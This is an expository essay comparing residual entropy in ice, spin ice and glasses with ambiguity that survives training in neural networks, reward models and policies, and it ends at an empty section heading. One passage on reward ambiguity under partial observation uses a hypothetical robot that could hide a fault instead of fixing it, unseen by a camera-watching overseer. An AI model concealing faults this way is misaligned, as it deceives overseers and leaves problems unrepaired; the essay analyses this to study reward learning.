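# Residual entropy as a model for ambiguity that survives training in reward models and policies

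## Residual entropy in physics: many ground states, or a system frozen before reaching one

Residual entropy is the entropy, or disorder, that a material keeps as its temperature approaches absolute zero. Most crystals keep none because their atoms settle into one regular pattern as they cool. Ordinary ice, solid carbon monoxide, glasses and some magnets do keep some, and there are two possible reasons. In some materials, an enormous number of arrangements share the lowest possible energy, so even ideal cooling would not select one. In others, the lowest-energy arrangement is unique, or nearly so, but the material stops rearranging before reaching it.

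Training a neural network raises a similar question. Developers adjust the network until it scores well on some measure, and two runs of the same procedure can produce networks with nearly equal scores that behave differently on some inputs. The two behaviours may score exactly the same, so that longer training on that measure will not decide between them, or one may score slightly better and longer training would have selected it. Physicists have well-defined terms for this distinction, but it can be hard to apply. They needed about fifty years to establish which kind of disorder ice has.

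### Counting arrangements

A configuration of a crystal of N molecules specifies where every atom sits and which way every molecule points. Each configuration has an energy that depends on how strongly the parts attract and repel one another, and a configuration with the lowest possible energy is called a ground state. In equilibrium at temperature T, a configuration of energy E occurs with probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy. At high temperature, energy differences have little effect on these probabilities, and the crystal moves among nearly all its configurations. As T falls towards zero, the probability concentrates on the ground states.

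Entropy measures how many configurations are still in play, on a logarithmic scale. If W configurations are equally likely,

S = k ln W.

The logarithm makes entropies add. Two independent crystals with W₁ and W₂ configurations have W₁ × W₂ configurations together, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If the configurations have unequal probabilities p, the formula becomes −k Σ p ln p, which reduces to k ln W when all the p are equal. Dropping the constant k gives the entropy in nats, so a choice between two equally likely configurations has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Chemists usually quote entropy per mole, about 6 × 10²³ molecules, and replace k with the gas constant R = 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin.

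Walther Nernst developed the third law of thermodynamics between 1906 and 1912. Under the common form of the law, the entropy S of a perfect crystal in equilibrium goes to zero as the temperature does, because the crystal has one ground state and ln 1 = 0.

Having a few ground states instead of one makes no practical difference to a crystal's entropy. Suppose a crystal of 10²³ molecules has six. Its entropy at absolute zero is ln 6, about 1.8 nats for the whole crystal, or roughly 10⁻²³ nats per molecule, which is too small for any instrument to detect. But if the number of ground states W grows exponentially with the number of molecules N, so that W = cᴺ for some constant c greater than 1, then ln W = N ln c, and each molecule contributes ln c however large the crystal is. *Experimental signatures of quantum and topological states in frustrated magnetism* (2023) makes the same distinction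 between ordinary ordered magnets, which typically have only a handful of ground states, and spin ice materials, which have exponentially many.

A simple model shows how residual entropy can arise. A spin, a tiny magnet that can point only up or down, sits on every corner of a grid of triangles, and neighbouring spins have lower energy when they point in opposite directions. At most two of the three pairs on any triangle can be opposite, a conflict physicists call frustration. Each triangle therefore has several lowest-energy arrangements, which combine to give the whole grid a very large number of them. In 1950 Gregory Wannier showed that the model stays disordered at every temperature and retains 0.323k of entropy per spin at absolute zero, a result that Gingras (2009), in *Spin Ice*, describes as the best-known example of the kind.

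### Pauling's count for ice

Ice was the first real substance in which residual entropy was noticed. No instrument measures entropy directly, so it had to be inferred from other measurements. A calorimeter measures heat capacity C, the heat a sample absorbs per degree of warming. The entropy gained between two temperatures is the integral of C/T over temperature T, plus the latent heat divided by the temperature wherever the sample melts or boils. This method gives only differences in entropy, but for a dilute gas the absolute entropy can be calculated from the molecules' rotational and vibrational energy levels, which spectroscopy reveals. If the entropy gained in warming the crystal from near absolute zero to a gas is less than the calculated value, the crystal must have had the missing entropy at the start.

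William Giauque and co-workers made this comparison for water in the early 1930s and found a shortfall well outside experimental error. Giauque and Stout refined the measurement in 1936 and found a shortfall of 3.44 J/mol K, with an uncertainty of about 0.2.

Linus Pauling had explained the number a year earlier. In ice, every oxygen atom has four oxygen neighbours at the corners of a tetrahedron, and one hydrogen lies on the line between each pair of neighbours. Each hydrogen belongs chemically to one of the two oxygens and sits closer to it, 0.96 ångströms away on a line 2.76 ångströms long, according to Gingras. So each hydrogen has two possible positions. In 1933 John Bernal and Ralph Fowler had set out the constraints now known as the ice rules. Each line has one hydrogen, and each oxygen has two hydrogens near it and two far from it, so that every molecule remains H₂O.

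Pauling counted the arrangements that obey both rules. N molecules have four bonds each, and every bond joins two molecules, which makes 2N bonds. With two positions per bond there are 2²ᴺ = 4ᴺ placements that satisfy the first rule. Now look at one oxygen. Its four hydrogens can be near or far in 2⁴ = 16 ways. One of these has all four near, four have three near, four have one near and one has none; these ten break the second rule. The other six have exactly two near. If one treats the oxygens as independent of each other, a fraction 6/16 of the placements passes the test at each of them, and

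W ≈ 4ᴺ × (6/16)ᴺ = (3/2)ᴺ.

The entropy is R ln(3/2) = 3.37 J/mol K, or 0.405 nats per molecule, which agrees with the measured value to well within experimental error. For 100 molecules, the first rule alone permits about 10⁶⁰ placements, and adding the second reduces that to about 4 × 10¹⁷.

The weak step is the assumption that the oxygens are independent. Bonds form closed rings in the crystal, so the condition at one oxygen is slightly correlated with the conditions at the others in its ring. Lars Onsager and M. Dupuis proved that 3/2 per molecule is a lower bound. In *Residual Entropy of Ordinary Ice from Multicanonical Simulations* (2006), Berg, Muguruma and Okamoto used computer simulations to estimate the true figure at 1.5074, which raises the entropy to 3.41 J/mol K. The correction is about a fifth of the experimental uncertainty, so they asked experimenters for a measurement roughly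 ten times as precise to detect it.

The measured shortfall depends on how many configurations the crystal was spread over when its hydrogens stopped moving. It would be the same if those configurations differed slightly in energy, as long as the differences were too small to matter at the temperature where the motion stopped. The agreement therefore does not establish that ice has (3/2)ᴺ ground states. Bernal and Fowler had themselves compared such ice to a glass, since its molecules would sit in regular places, as in any crystal, but point in irregular directions. That comparison suggests the other cause of residual entropy, a system freezing before it reaches a ground state.

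### Disorder left by freezing

Carbon monoxide is the textbook case. The two ends of the molecule are nearly alike, and each molecule in the crystal can point either way. If both orientations were equally likely for every molecule, the residual entropy would be R ln 2 = 5.76 J/mol K. The measured value is lower. Kozliak and Lambert (2008), in *Residual Entropy, the Third Law and Latent Heat*, give 4.6 J/mol K, while Suga (1995), in *Interplay of phase and glass transitions in crystals*, cites 4.4 J/mol K from the original 1932 experiment. Either figure corresponds to about 1.7 equally likely orientations per molecule instead of 2.

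The crystal keeps this entropy because it freezes before reaching its lowest-energy arrangement, not because several arrangements tie for lowest energy. The ends of the molecule carry slight opposite charges, so an ordered arrangement has lower energy, and theory puts the temperature at which the crystal should adopt it near 5 K. But molecules have to turn end over end to get there, and their neighbours obstruct the turn. This obstruction is a kinetic barrier, meaning anything that makes the move from one arrangement to another slow, and molecules have less thermal energy to overcome it as the crystal cools. Suga and colleagues remeasured the heat capacity in the 1970s and found that the turning stops at about 18 K, well above the ordering temperature. Samples held at 16 K for 19 hours, or at 15 K for 39 hours, relaxed to a more ordered state with less entropy. Kozliak and Lambert explain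 the gap below R ln 2 by partial alignment already present when the liquid solidified; Suga describes short-range order beginning to form just as the motion freezes. On both accounts, the leftover entropy is frozen disorder, and its amount depends on how far the ordering had got.

Whether disorder freezes in generally depends on how a material's relaxation time compares with the time the experimenter allows for cooling. The relaxation time is how long the material needs to readjust after a small change of temperature, and it usually grows steeply on cooling. While it is much shorter than the cooling time, the material stays in equilibrium. Once it becomes longer, the material undergoes a glass transition, in which the arrangement stays as it was at the crossover and further cooling removes heat but leaves the disorder. Rubidium cyanide narrowly fails to order. Its cyanide ions, also nearly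 symmetrical rods, stop turning at around 30 K, where relaxation takes about a thousand seconds, roughly as long as a single heat-capacity reading. From the heat capacity just above that temperature, Suga calculated that the ions would order at 24.5 K, but that they would need about 53 days to do so there.

Ordinary glass forms from liquids in the same way. Glycerol melts at 291 K, but the liquid can be cooled far below that without crystallising. It is then metastable, meaning that it is settled with respect to small rearrangements but has no quick way to form the lower-energy crystal. At about 180 K even the small rearrangements become too slow, and the liquid turns to glass. *Ordering Processes in Some Disordered Systems* (Suga, 1983) distinguishes the failure to crystallise from the later freezing of small rearrangements, because time affects them differently. A glass left for long enough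 may relax towards the metastable liquid, which is a small adjustment within the same kind of structure, or it may crystallise into a different kind.

Since the result depends on a race, it depends on the cooling rate. Slower cooling lets the material keep pace to a lower temperature and leaves less disorder behind. The rate can even change which substance one gets. Suga's group found that liquid ethanol becomes a glass only at more than 50 K per minute. At a moderate rate it first forms a metastable crystal, whose molecules sit on a regular lattice but point in irregular directions, and those directions then freeze. The heat capacities that three earlier groups had published for undercooled liquid ethanol matched this crystal, so for some sixty years chemists had probably been measuring the wrong thing. (Physicists still argue about whether one particular piece of glass, stuck in one particular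 arrangement, has any residual entropy at all.)

### Ice and spin ice: which cause is it?

Work on ice over the following decades indicated that ice, like carbon monoxide, has a single ordered ground state that it fails to reach on cooling. The earlier evidence had suggested that ice instead has a great many ground states.

The first sign that ice might freeze before reaching a ground state was how slowly its hydrogens rearrange. Suga's group cooled pure ice quickly, insulated it and watched its temperature rise slowly as the hydrogens rearranged and gave off heat. The relaxation time was one hour at 107.6 K and 145 hours at 89.4 K. The heat meant that the arrangements Pauling had counted as equal could not all have the same energy, which Pauling had hesitantly suggested, as Berg and colleagues point out. Some theorists expected an ordered form below about 60 K, but Suga's extrapolation implied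 that pure ice would take geological time to reach it. Others doubted that the ordered form existed, and one computer study in 1980 found that the disordered arrangements were lower in energy on average than the ordered structure it had assumed.

To let the ice reach an ordered state, researchers added impurities that made the hydrogens move faster. Hydrogen fluoride shortened the relaxation time thirtyfold at 90 K, which was still not enough, but potassium hydroxide worked. Suga reports an experiment in which researchers froze a dilute potassium hydroxide solution, cooled the ice to 50 K and warmed it slowly. Above 60 K, the sample began to give off heat. They kept it near 65 K for about a week until the heat stopped, cooled it to 13 K and measured its heat capacity as it warmed. The heat capacity peaked sharply at 72 K, where the hydrogens went from an ordered pattern back to disorder.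 The entropy of this transition was 2.32 J/mol K, about two thirds of Pauling's total. Neutron diffraction later confirmed the ordered structure, now called ice XI.

Researchers disagree about whether the additive only helps the hydrogens move faster or creates the ordered phase itself. Suga argued that it only speeds them up, because the transition came at the same temperature at two different concentrations of potassium hydroxide, as one would expect of a catalyst. *Stability of ferroelectric ice* (2010) presents a calculation in which the ice XI structure is stable only with some of the additive in it, and pure ice must have a different ordered form at a lower temperature. Measurements on pure ice favour Suga's view. *Proton ordering dynamics of H2O ice* (2015) reports electrical signs of a transition into ice XI at 58.9 K on cooling, and out of it at 73.4 K on warming. Both sides expect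 pure ice to have an ordered ground state, so on either view its Pauling entropy is frozen disorder.

The ordering transition is hard to complete even with doping. *Electronic and Nuclear Quantum Effects on the Ice XI/Ice Ih Phase Transition* (2015) describes how pure ice passes through a glass transition at 100–110 K, which locks the hydrogens in place before they can order. *Ab initio simulation of the first-order proton-ordering transition in water ice* (2026) reports that potassium hydroxide cuts the ordering time from years to days, though its figure of years for undoped ice is much shorter than Suga's geological estimate. In one series of experiments on doped heavy ice, reviewed in *Ice structures, patterns, and processes* (2012), careful annealing raised the ordered share of the sample to only around 12 per cent.

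The same problem arises in spin ice at temperatures a hundred times lower, and there it remains unsolved. In dysprosium titanate, Dy₂Ti₂O₇, the magnetic dysprosium atoms sit at the corners of tetrahedra that touch only at those corners, and each spin points either into or out of a given tetrahedron. The energy is lowest when two spins point in and two point out, which is equivalent to the ice rule. Pauling's argument therefore applies here too. N spins have 2ᴺ configurations, and 6 of the 16 possible configurations of each of the N/2 tetrahedra satisfy the rule, which leaves (3/2)^(N/2). Per mole of spins, the entropy is (R/2) ln(3/2), or about 1.68 J/mol K. Arthur Ramirez and co-workers tested this in 1999 by measuring the magnetic heat capacity from 0.3 to 10 K. At the top of that range the spins are fully disordered and must have entropy R ln 2 = 5.76 J/mol K. The measured heat capacity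 accounted for only 3.9, which left 1.86 in the frozen material. Gingras notes that later work on single crystals came even closer to Pauling's figure.

Apart from the independence approximation, the count is exact only if each spin interacts with its nearest neighbours alone, but magnetic forces reach further. The dipolar spin ice model includes these longer-range forces and predicts that they give the tied states slightly different energies, so the material should order at about 0.15 K. Pomaranski, Yaraskavitch and colleagues (2013), in *Absence of Pauling's residual entropy in thermally equilibrated Dy2Ti2O7*, gave their sample about 10⁵ seconds, more than a day, to settle at each temperature, and found that the heat capacity rose again below 0.5 K. Extra heat capacity at low temperature means that the spins lose more entropy as they cool, and by the paper's figures the Pauling entropy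 was gone. On this reading, the earlier experiments had not given the spins enough time to settle.

Giblin, Twengström and colleagues (2018), in *Pauling entropy, metastability and equilibrium in Dy2Ti2O7 spin ice*, disputed the result. They mapped the spin correlations by neutron scattering at 0.35 K and saw no difference between cooling within minutes and cooling over a longer schedule than Pomaranski and colleagues had used. No sign of order developed over more than three weeks between 0.35 and 0.4 K. They also measured the heat capacity of samples made from different isotopes of dysprosium, because some of the nuclei are magnetic too and absorb heat. After they subtracted the nuclear part, the curves for natural dysprosium and the non-magnetic isotope coincided, and neither rose again above 0.5 K. They thought crystal defects were the most likely cause of the 2013 upturn, because defects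 add energy levels and so add heat capacity. They explained that Ramirez's quick method had come out nearly right because it missed some slow heat from the spins and failed to subtract a roughly equal amount from the nuclei.

This is strong evidence against a loss of entropy at 0.5 K, but it doesn't settle whether the entropy persists to absolute zero. Giblin and colleagues expect the Pauling entropy to disappear at some lower temperature. *Magnetic monopole relaxation effects in spin ice Dy2Ti2O7* (2022) reports a search between 0.1 and 0.2 K that found no transition. However, the instrument's slowest cycle lasted ten seconds, and a material that needs a day to settle at 0.5 K could easily be too slow for it to detect one. The 2022 paper leaves open both this explanation and a quantum-mechanical one.

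Reversing one spin in spin ice breaks the ice rule in two adjoining tetrahedra. The two faults, known as magnetic monopoles, can then drift apart through further reversals, rearranging the spins along their tracks. Creating a pair takes energy, so hardly any exist at low temperatures, and below about 0.65 K the time the spins need to rearrange grows exponentially. Without faults, the spins can pass between ice-rule states only if a whole closed loop of at least six reverses together. *Topological spin freezing in frustrated quantum materials* (2026) therefore traces the freezing to the ice rule itself instead of to random impurities. The rule that produces so many near-ground states also obstructs movement between them. Ice and spin ice therefore have residual entropy for both reasons. The strong forces give a vast number of configurations equal energy, and motion stops before weaker forces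 can favor some over others.

Experimenters can distinguish the two causes in two ways. They can wait longer or add a catalyst, which gives the system a better chance of reaching a ground state and should leave the energies of its states unchanged. They can also alter those energies by changing the material. *Suppression of Pauling's Residual Entropy in Dilute Spin Ice (Dy1-xYx)2Ti2O7* (2015) reports that when non-magnetic yttrium replaces more than a fifth of the dysprosium, extrapolation to absolute zero suggests that no residual entropy is left. Residual entropy that disappears with a longer wait or a catalyst was frozen disorder, but if it persists, the test is much less informative because the wait may still have been too short.

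### The terms of training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples. Gradient descent does this by repeatedly working out how a slight change in each weight would change the loss, then moving all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Each step normally uses only a small random batch of the examples, so the path is noisy. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Runs that differ only in their seeds are the closest equivalent in machine learning to cooling the same liquid several times.

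In the comparison with physics, the loss corresponds to energy, a setting of the weights to a configuration, and a setting with the lowest possible loss to a ground state. Temperature has no single counterpart, although the noise in the training steps has some of the same effects.

Chatbot training involves two models, a reward model and a policy. Developers show people pairs of responses to the same request and record which one each person prefers. They use these comparisons to train the reward model, a network that scores responses, to give preferred responses higher scores. The policy, in practice the language model itself, gives each possible response a probability. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. The reward model and the policy each have their own objective and search, so ambiguity can enter at either stage, because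 many solutions are equally optimal or because the search stops before reaching an optimum.

The nearly tied configurations in real ice and spin ice probably never have exactly equal energies, because some weak force always distinguishes them. Trained systems are simpler in this respect, because a training objective is a formula that somebody wrote down, and two different settings of the weights can give it exactly the same value.

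## What is counted when a trained system is called degenerate

In physics, an energy level is degenerate when several states share it. An optimum in training can likewise be degenerate, but the number of solutions that share it depends on whether a solution means a setting of the weights, a function that the network computes, a response that a policy gives, or a reward function that fits people's recorded preferences. These counts can differ by thousands of nats for the same network, and a large count need not mean that the network's behaviour is uncertain.

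### Weights and the functions they compute

Start by treating every setting of the weights as a separate solution. Weights usually vary continuously, so a volume takes the place of the number of configurations in the entropy formula,

S(ε) = ln Vol{w : L(w) ≤ ε},

where w is the full list of weights, L(w) is the loss and ε is a small tolerance.

Much of this volume consists of copies of the same network. Suppose a layer has 512 hidden units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, only changes the order in which the next layer adds the same numbers, so the network's output is the same for every input. If no two units are identical, there are 512! such orders, or ln(512!) ≈ 2,686 nats.

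There are also continuous families of copies. Many networks use hidden units that pass on a positive sum unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number does not change what the network computes. The blog post *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* lists several symmetries of this kind. It concludes that when many weight settings compute the same function, the right thing to study is the space of functions.

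To count functions, add up the probability of all the weight settings that compute the same function f and call the total P(f). The behavioural entropy is then

H = −Σ P(f) ln P(f).

Suppose a network has to learn a yes-or-no rule for pairs of bits, and the training data give the right answer for 00, 01 and 10 but omit 11. Two functions fit the data, so the behavioural entropy is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, even if the network has 512 hidden units. Reordering the units multiplies the number of weight settings for both functions by the same factor, which cancels out of P(f). Other kinds of redundancy don't cancel. A unit whose outgoing weights are zero can have any incoming weights, so a function that leaves many units unused tends to occupy more of weight space. That could make training more likely to find it, and researchers have tested this by measuring the volume of weight space that functions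 occupy.

Physicists have had to make a similar distinction, between the number of ground states and the number of large-scale patterns among them. In one kind of spin glass, some randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring spins have lower energy when they point the same way, and the other pairs have lower energy when they point opposite ways. Hartmann estimated that the three-dimensional version has a residual entropy of 0.051k per spin, and took this as evidence for a theory in which it has many different large-scale ground states. *Evidence for the double degeneracy of the ground-state* gives the counterexample of a material with one repeating pattern, where each repeated cell contains a small cluster of spins that can flip without changing the energy. With n clusters, the material has 2ⁿ ground states and an entropy of n ln 2, but all these states share one large-scale pattern.

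An entropy defined from a volume also depends on the units. Measuring every weight in units a tenth as large raises the entropy of a network with n weights by n ln 10 without changing the network. The difference in entropy between two sets of solutions stays the same. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the weights as the coordinates of atoms and the loss as their energy. It uses methods from molecular simulation to map how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance, starting with a network of 116 parameters. These methods set the zero of entropy arbitrarily, so only differences between points on the map are meaningful.

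Even differences in entropy depend on the measure, the rule that assigns a size to each region of weight space. Suppose a network has a single weight, and computes one function when the weight is between 0.01 and 0.1 and another when it is between 0.1 and 1. On an ordinary scale the second interval is ten times as long, so its entropy is higher by ln 10, about 2.3 nats. On a logarithmic scale the intervals are equally long and the difference is zero. Counting the numbers a computer can store doesn't avoid the choice of measure, because floating-point numbers, the usual format, lie closer together near zero, and the two intervals contain roughly as many of them. Perhaps the most defensible measure is the distribution from which the initial weights are drawn, since it at least describes a step that happens in training.

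### Responses and rewards

A policy with fixed weights still gives random responses. For a request x, the entropy of its responses is

H = −Σ π(y|x) ln π(y|x),

where π(y|x) is the probability of response y. Suppose a policy answers a yes-or-no question in four equally likely ways, three of them wordings of yes and one of them no. Its entropy over wordings is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Over answers, which have probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, it is 0.56 nats.

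In *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, Song and Zhu (2026) merged responses in this way in an experiment where a language model repeatedly chose which of eight safety tests to run next. They drew 4,096 responses for each current test and recorded only which test each response selected. The entropy of that choice was at most ln 7, or 1.95 nats, however varied the texts were, because there were only seven other tests to choose from.

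Many researchers instead report the average entropy per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Internalize the Temperature* (2026) describes a policy whose mean token entropy had fallen below 0.08 nats during reinforcement learning. A policy can seem almost deterministic by this measure and still produce varied responses, because the entropy of a whole response is the sum of the entropies of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. At 0.08 nats per token, a thousand-token response would have 80 nats. The figure does not show whether the policy varies its conclusions or only its phrasing.

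The count of reward functions is a property of the data, before anyone trains a network on them. Different reward functions can predict exactly the same human choices, and then no number of comparisons will separate them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes this ambiguity for people who see only part of what an AI system does. Apart from a constant added to every total, which cannot affect a choice between two, the reward functions that fit as well as the true one R are

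{R′ : R′ − R ∈ ker(B∘Γ)}.

Here Γ adds up the rewards of single states into a total for each sequence of states, and B averages these totals over the sequences that a person thinks could have produced what they saw. The kernel, written ker, is the set of changes to the reward that this calculation maps to zero. The result assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can represent any reward function, and knowledge of B and of how consistently people choose what they judge better.

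Suppose a camera shows the same picture whether a robot has fixed a fault or hidden it, and the viewer thinks the two equally likely. The viewer will judge the picture by the average of the two rewards, so rewards of 1 for fixing and 1 for hiding predict the same choices as 2 and 0, or 0 and 2. If these were the only candidates and equally probable, the entropy would be ln 3, or 1.10 nats. But any two rewards that average 1 fit equally well, and these pairs form a continuous line. Their entropy is −∫ p(R|D) ln p(R|D) dR, where p(R|D) is the probability density for the reward function R given the data D. This value depends on the units used, as the volume of weight space does.

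People who infer rewards from observed behaviour use some of this vocabulary. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) discusses the "ambiguity and degeneracy" of reward hypotheses, though its example of a degenerate reward is the trivial one that is zero everywhere. It also covers methods that use the entropy of the remaining hypotheses to decide where to ask for more information. No published work seems to apply the term residual entropy to ambiguous rewards, so the comparison with ice connects two separate literatures.

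### Does one piece of glass have residual entropy?

Heat measurements on glasses give a positive entropy near absolute zero, even though a piece of glass at that temperature stays in one arrangement of atoms, which suggests an entropy of zero because ln 1 = 0. Daniel Kivelson and Howard Reiss argued in 1999 that zero is correct and the measured value is an artefact, because adding up C/T (heat capacity divided by temperature) gives the change in entropy only for reversible processes, and the glass transition is not reversible. In *Residual Entropy of Glasses and the Third Law Expression*, Shirai (2022) replies that careful measurement can make the irreversible part negligible, and that the residual entropy is still there.

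Gupta and Mauro (2007), in *The laboratory glass transition*, also arrived at zero residual entropy, but by counting only the arrangements that the material visits during the experiment. As a liquid cools, its arrangements split into groups, and in that time it can move within a group but not between groups. On their definition, the liquid loses entropy at the glass transition by the amount −k Σ P ln P, where P is the probability of ending up in each group. Further cooling confines the glass to a single arrangement, so its entropy falls to zero. A loss of entropy with no release of heat seems to break the second law of thermodynamics. They replied that the law applies to spontaneous processes, whereas here the observer imposes the constraint by watching for a limited time.

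Goldstein (2008), in *On the reality of residual entropies of glasses and disordered crystals*, rejected the claim that the entropy vanishes on freezing, because one could then turn heat into work with no compensating change elsewhere, which the second law forbids. Goldstein (2011), in *On the reality of the residual entropies of glasses and disordered crystals*, argued against counting only the arrangements a material visits. In any conceivable measurement, a material visits only a minute share of the arrangements open to it, and an entropy based on that share would be too low by at least 20 orders of magnitude.

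In *Comment on "Glass Transition, Crystallization of Glass-Forming Melts, and Entropy"*, Zanotto and Mauro (2018) accepted that averaging over many samples gives a positive residual entropy, while averaging over time in one sample gives zero. They preferred the time average, arguing that the sample average would also give glass some heat capacity at absolute zero, contrary to experiment. Goldstein had already disputed in 2011 that the sample average has this consequence.

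The time-average definition is poorly suited to studying how disorder arose, because it does not reflect that fast cooling leaves more disorder than slow cooling. *Non equilibrium entropy of glasses formed by continuous cooling* applies such a definition to selenium at cooling rates from 10⁻¹² to 10¹² kelvin per second. The calculated entropy at absolute zero is zero at every rate, because the sample always ends in one arrangement.

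Shirai judges that most of the field now accepts residual entropy as real, but reconciles this view with the opposing one. The entropy is zero if we count only the arrangement the sample is in, and positive if we also count the others it could have frozen into. Goldstein's argument is a strong reason to count the others for glass. It does not apply to a neural network, which has no heat to turn into work, so either convention is acceptable for a network if we state which one we are using.

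### One network, or the procedure that produced it

Training leaves one setting of the weights, which computes one function, so the entropy over settings and the entropy over functions are both zero. A trained reward model gives each response one score, and a trained policy is random only in which response it samples. Before the run, the outcome was uncertain because it depended on the seed.

One identity covers both kinds of uncertainty. For a given request,

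H(total) = average H(within a run) + I(output; run).

The total is the entropy of the output when one first picks a run at random and then draws a response from that run's model. The average on the right is the randomness of a single model. The last term, called the mutual information, is the amount by which knowing the run reduces uncertainty about the output. It is zero if every run gives the same probabilities. Take a question with two acceptable answers, A and B:

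| Behaviour of the runs | Total | Within a run | Between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run answers A half the time | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Half the runs answer A 90% of the time, the others B 90% of the time | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Half the runs always answer A, the others always B | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

Drawing one answer from each run gives A about half the time in all three cases, so telling the cases apart requires several answers from the same run.

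Dhar and Lebowitz (2010), in *Restricted equilibrium ensembles*, calculated the same division exactly for a simple model of a glass. Particles sit on a line of sites and can hop one or two sites. In the glass phase the one-site hops stop, so the spacing between two neighbours changes only by twos, and an odd spacing stays odd. In their example, the total entropy at the point where the one-site hops stop is ln 4, or 1.386 nats per particle. Of that, 0.636 comes from uncertainty about which spacings are odd and 0.750 from motion that continues. They trace the controversy over glass to disagreement about whether to include the 0.636. Someone who had prepared the sample with a known pattern of odd and even spacings would leave it out.

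In the glass model, a snapshot of the particles shows the whole frozen pattern. A network's outputs reveal much less about its weights. This is useful here because two runs that differ only in the order of their hidden units have different weights but identical outputs, so the 2,686 nats from reordering add nothing to I(output; run).

Within-run entropy is a property of a single trained model, so it can be estimated from that model alone, and a copy of the file has the same amount. Between-run entropy is a property of the training procedure and depends on what one chooses to vary between runs: the initial weights, the order of the data, or perhaps the people who supplied the comparisons. A single released model has no between-run entropy, although the procedure that produced it may have plenty. Measuring it takes many runs, and n equally weighted runs can show at most ln n nats, which is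 about 2.3 nats for ten runs.

### Three temperatures

In machine learning, "temperature" can mean at least three things, and the entropy that remains at zero temperature depends on which of them is lowered.

Training on random batches adds noise to the gradient, which affects the weights. The variance of this noise is inversely proportional to the batch size, and a higher learning rate magnifies its effect by lengthening each step. Over a fixed amount of training, the accumulated noise scales roughly as the learning rate divided by the batch size, and researchers often treat that ratio as a temperature. The analogy is loose because thermal noise in a simple liquid is equally strong in every direction, whereas Yang and colleagues note that gradient noise is much stronger in some directions than in others.

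The KL coefficient β is part of the objective. Reinforcement learning on a language model often maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy. The policy that does this best is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the form of the physicists' exp(−E/kT), and Song and Zhu accordingly treat β as a temperature and negative reward as energy. A close relative is the entropy coefficient α in methods that maximise reward plus α times the policy's entropy, which *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) also calls a temperature. If the reference policy gives n responses equal probability, the KL divergence from it is ln n − H(π), so penalising divergence amounts to rewarding entropy.

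The sampling temperature τ applies when a policy generates text. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results, so a τ below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely.

An example with one-token responses shows how differently β and τ behave. Let the reference policy give A a probability of 0.3, B 0.2 and C 0.5, and let A and B each earn a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0. At β = 0.25, the optimal policy gives C less than 2 per cent. The ratio of A to B stays at 3 to 2 at every β because their rewards are equal. As β goes to zero, so does the probability of C, and A and B end up with 0.6 and 0.4, which leaves 0.67 nats of entropy. *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) proves this limit for rewards that mark each response right or wrong. Lowering τ to zero in the resulting policy leaves only A and no entropy. Lowering τ to zero in the reference policy leaves only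 C, the one response with no reward, because sampling does not depend on the reward.

Setting τ to zero removes the entropy within each run, except where there are exact ties, but it does not make separate runs agree. Reducing the gradient noise to zero at the end of training does not make them agree either, because each run stays near the solution it had already reached.

Song and Zhu's experiments show a similar difference between β and τ in real models. They tested whether a single number for each safety test, like a height on a map, could account for which way the model tended to move between tests. Training that corresponded to progressively lower β strengthened this pattern. Lowering τ from 1 to 0.7 in the same trained models concentrated their choices and raised the average reward, but did not strengthen the pattern.

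The sampling temperature can still affect the weights if developers change it while the policy is generating its own training data. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares two runs with no KL penalty. At a temperature of 0.6, the policy's entropy either started extremely low or fell almost to zero within about 100 steps, and learning later stalled. At 1.0, the entropy also declined eventually, but the policy learned more early on. *Internalize the Temperature* describes a way to train the effect of a higher temperature into the weights. The researchers trained the policy whose entropy was below 0.08 nats to imitate its own output probabilities at a temperature of 1.2. This raised its entropy at the ordinary temperature of 1.0, and further reinforcement learning reached a higher reward than it did without this step.

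The β that developers choose may also differ from the temperature that best describes the trained policy. The formula for π* assumes that training has reached the optimum, but Song and Zhu's runs made only a limited number of updates. The models' measured behaviour matched that of an optimal policy with a temperature 3.04 times the nominal β in the safety-testing task and 3.45 times in a second task, which involved choosing steps in a physics problem.

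## What human comparisons leave undetermined in a reward model

To turn people's choices between pairs of responses into scores, developers usually rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt x and two responses A and B, the Bradley–Terry model is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

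Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves every probability, and the loss, unchanged. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, note that this holds for any constant C(x), which may differ from prompt to prompt. Even the simplest reward model therefore has no unique optimum, because one number per prompt is left free. This constant doesn't affect the optimal policy, because it scales the weight of every response to the prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized.

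The constant does matter when combining several reward models. If one model scores two responses 1 and 2 and another scores them 11 and 12, the models agree on how much better the second response is, but the lower score always comes from the first model. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to take minimums and medians across models, so they added a small penalty on the square of r(x, A) + r(x, B) for each compared pair. The penalty pushes this sum towards zero, which fixes the constant by convention.

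### When ambiguity is harmless

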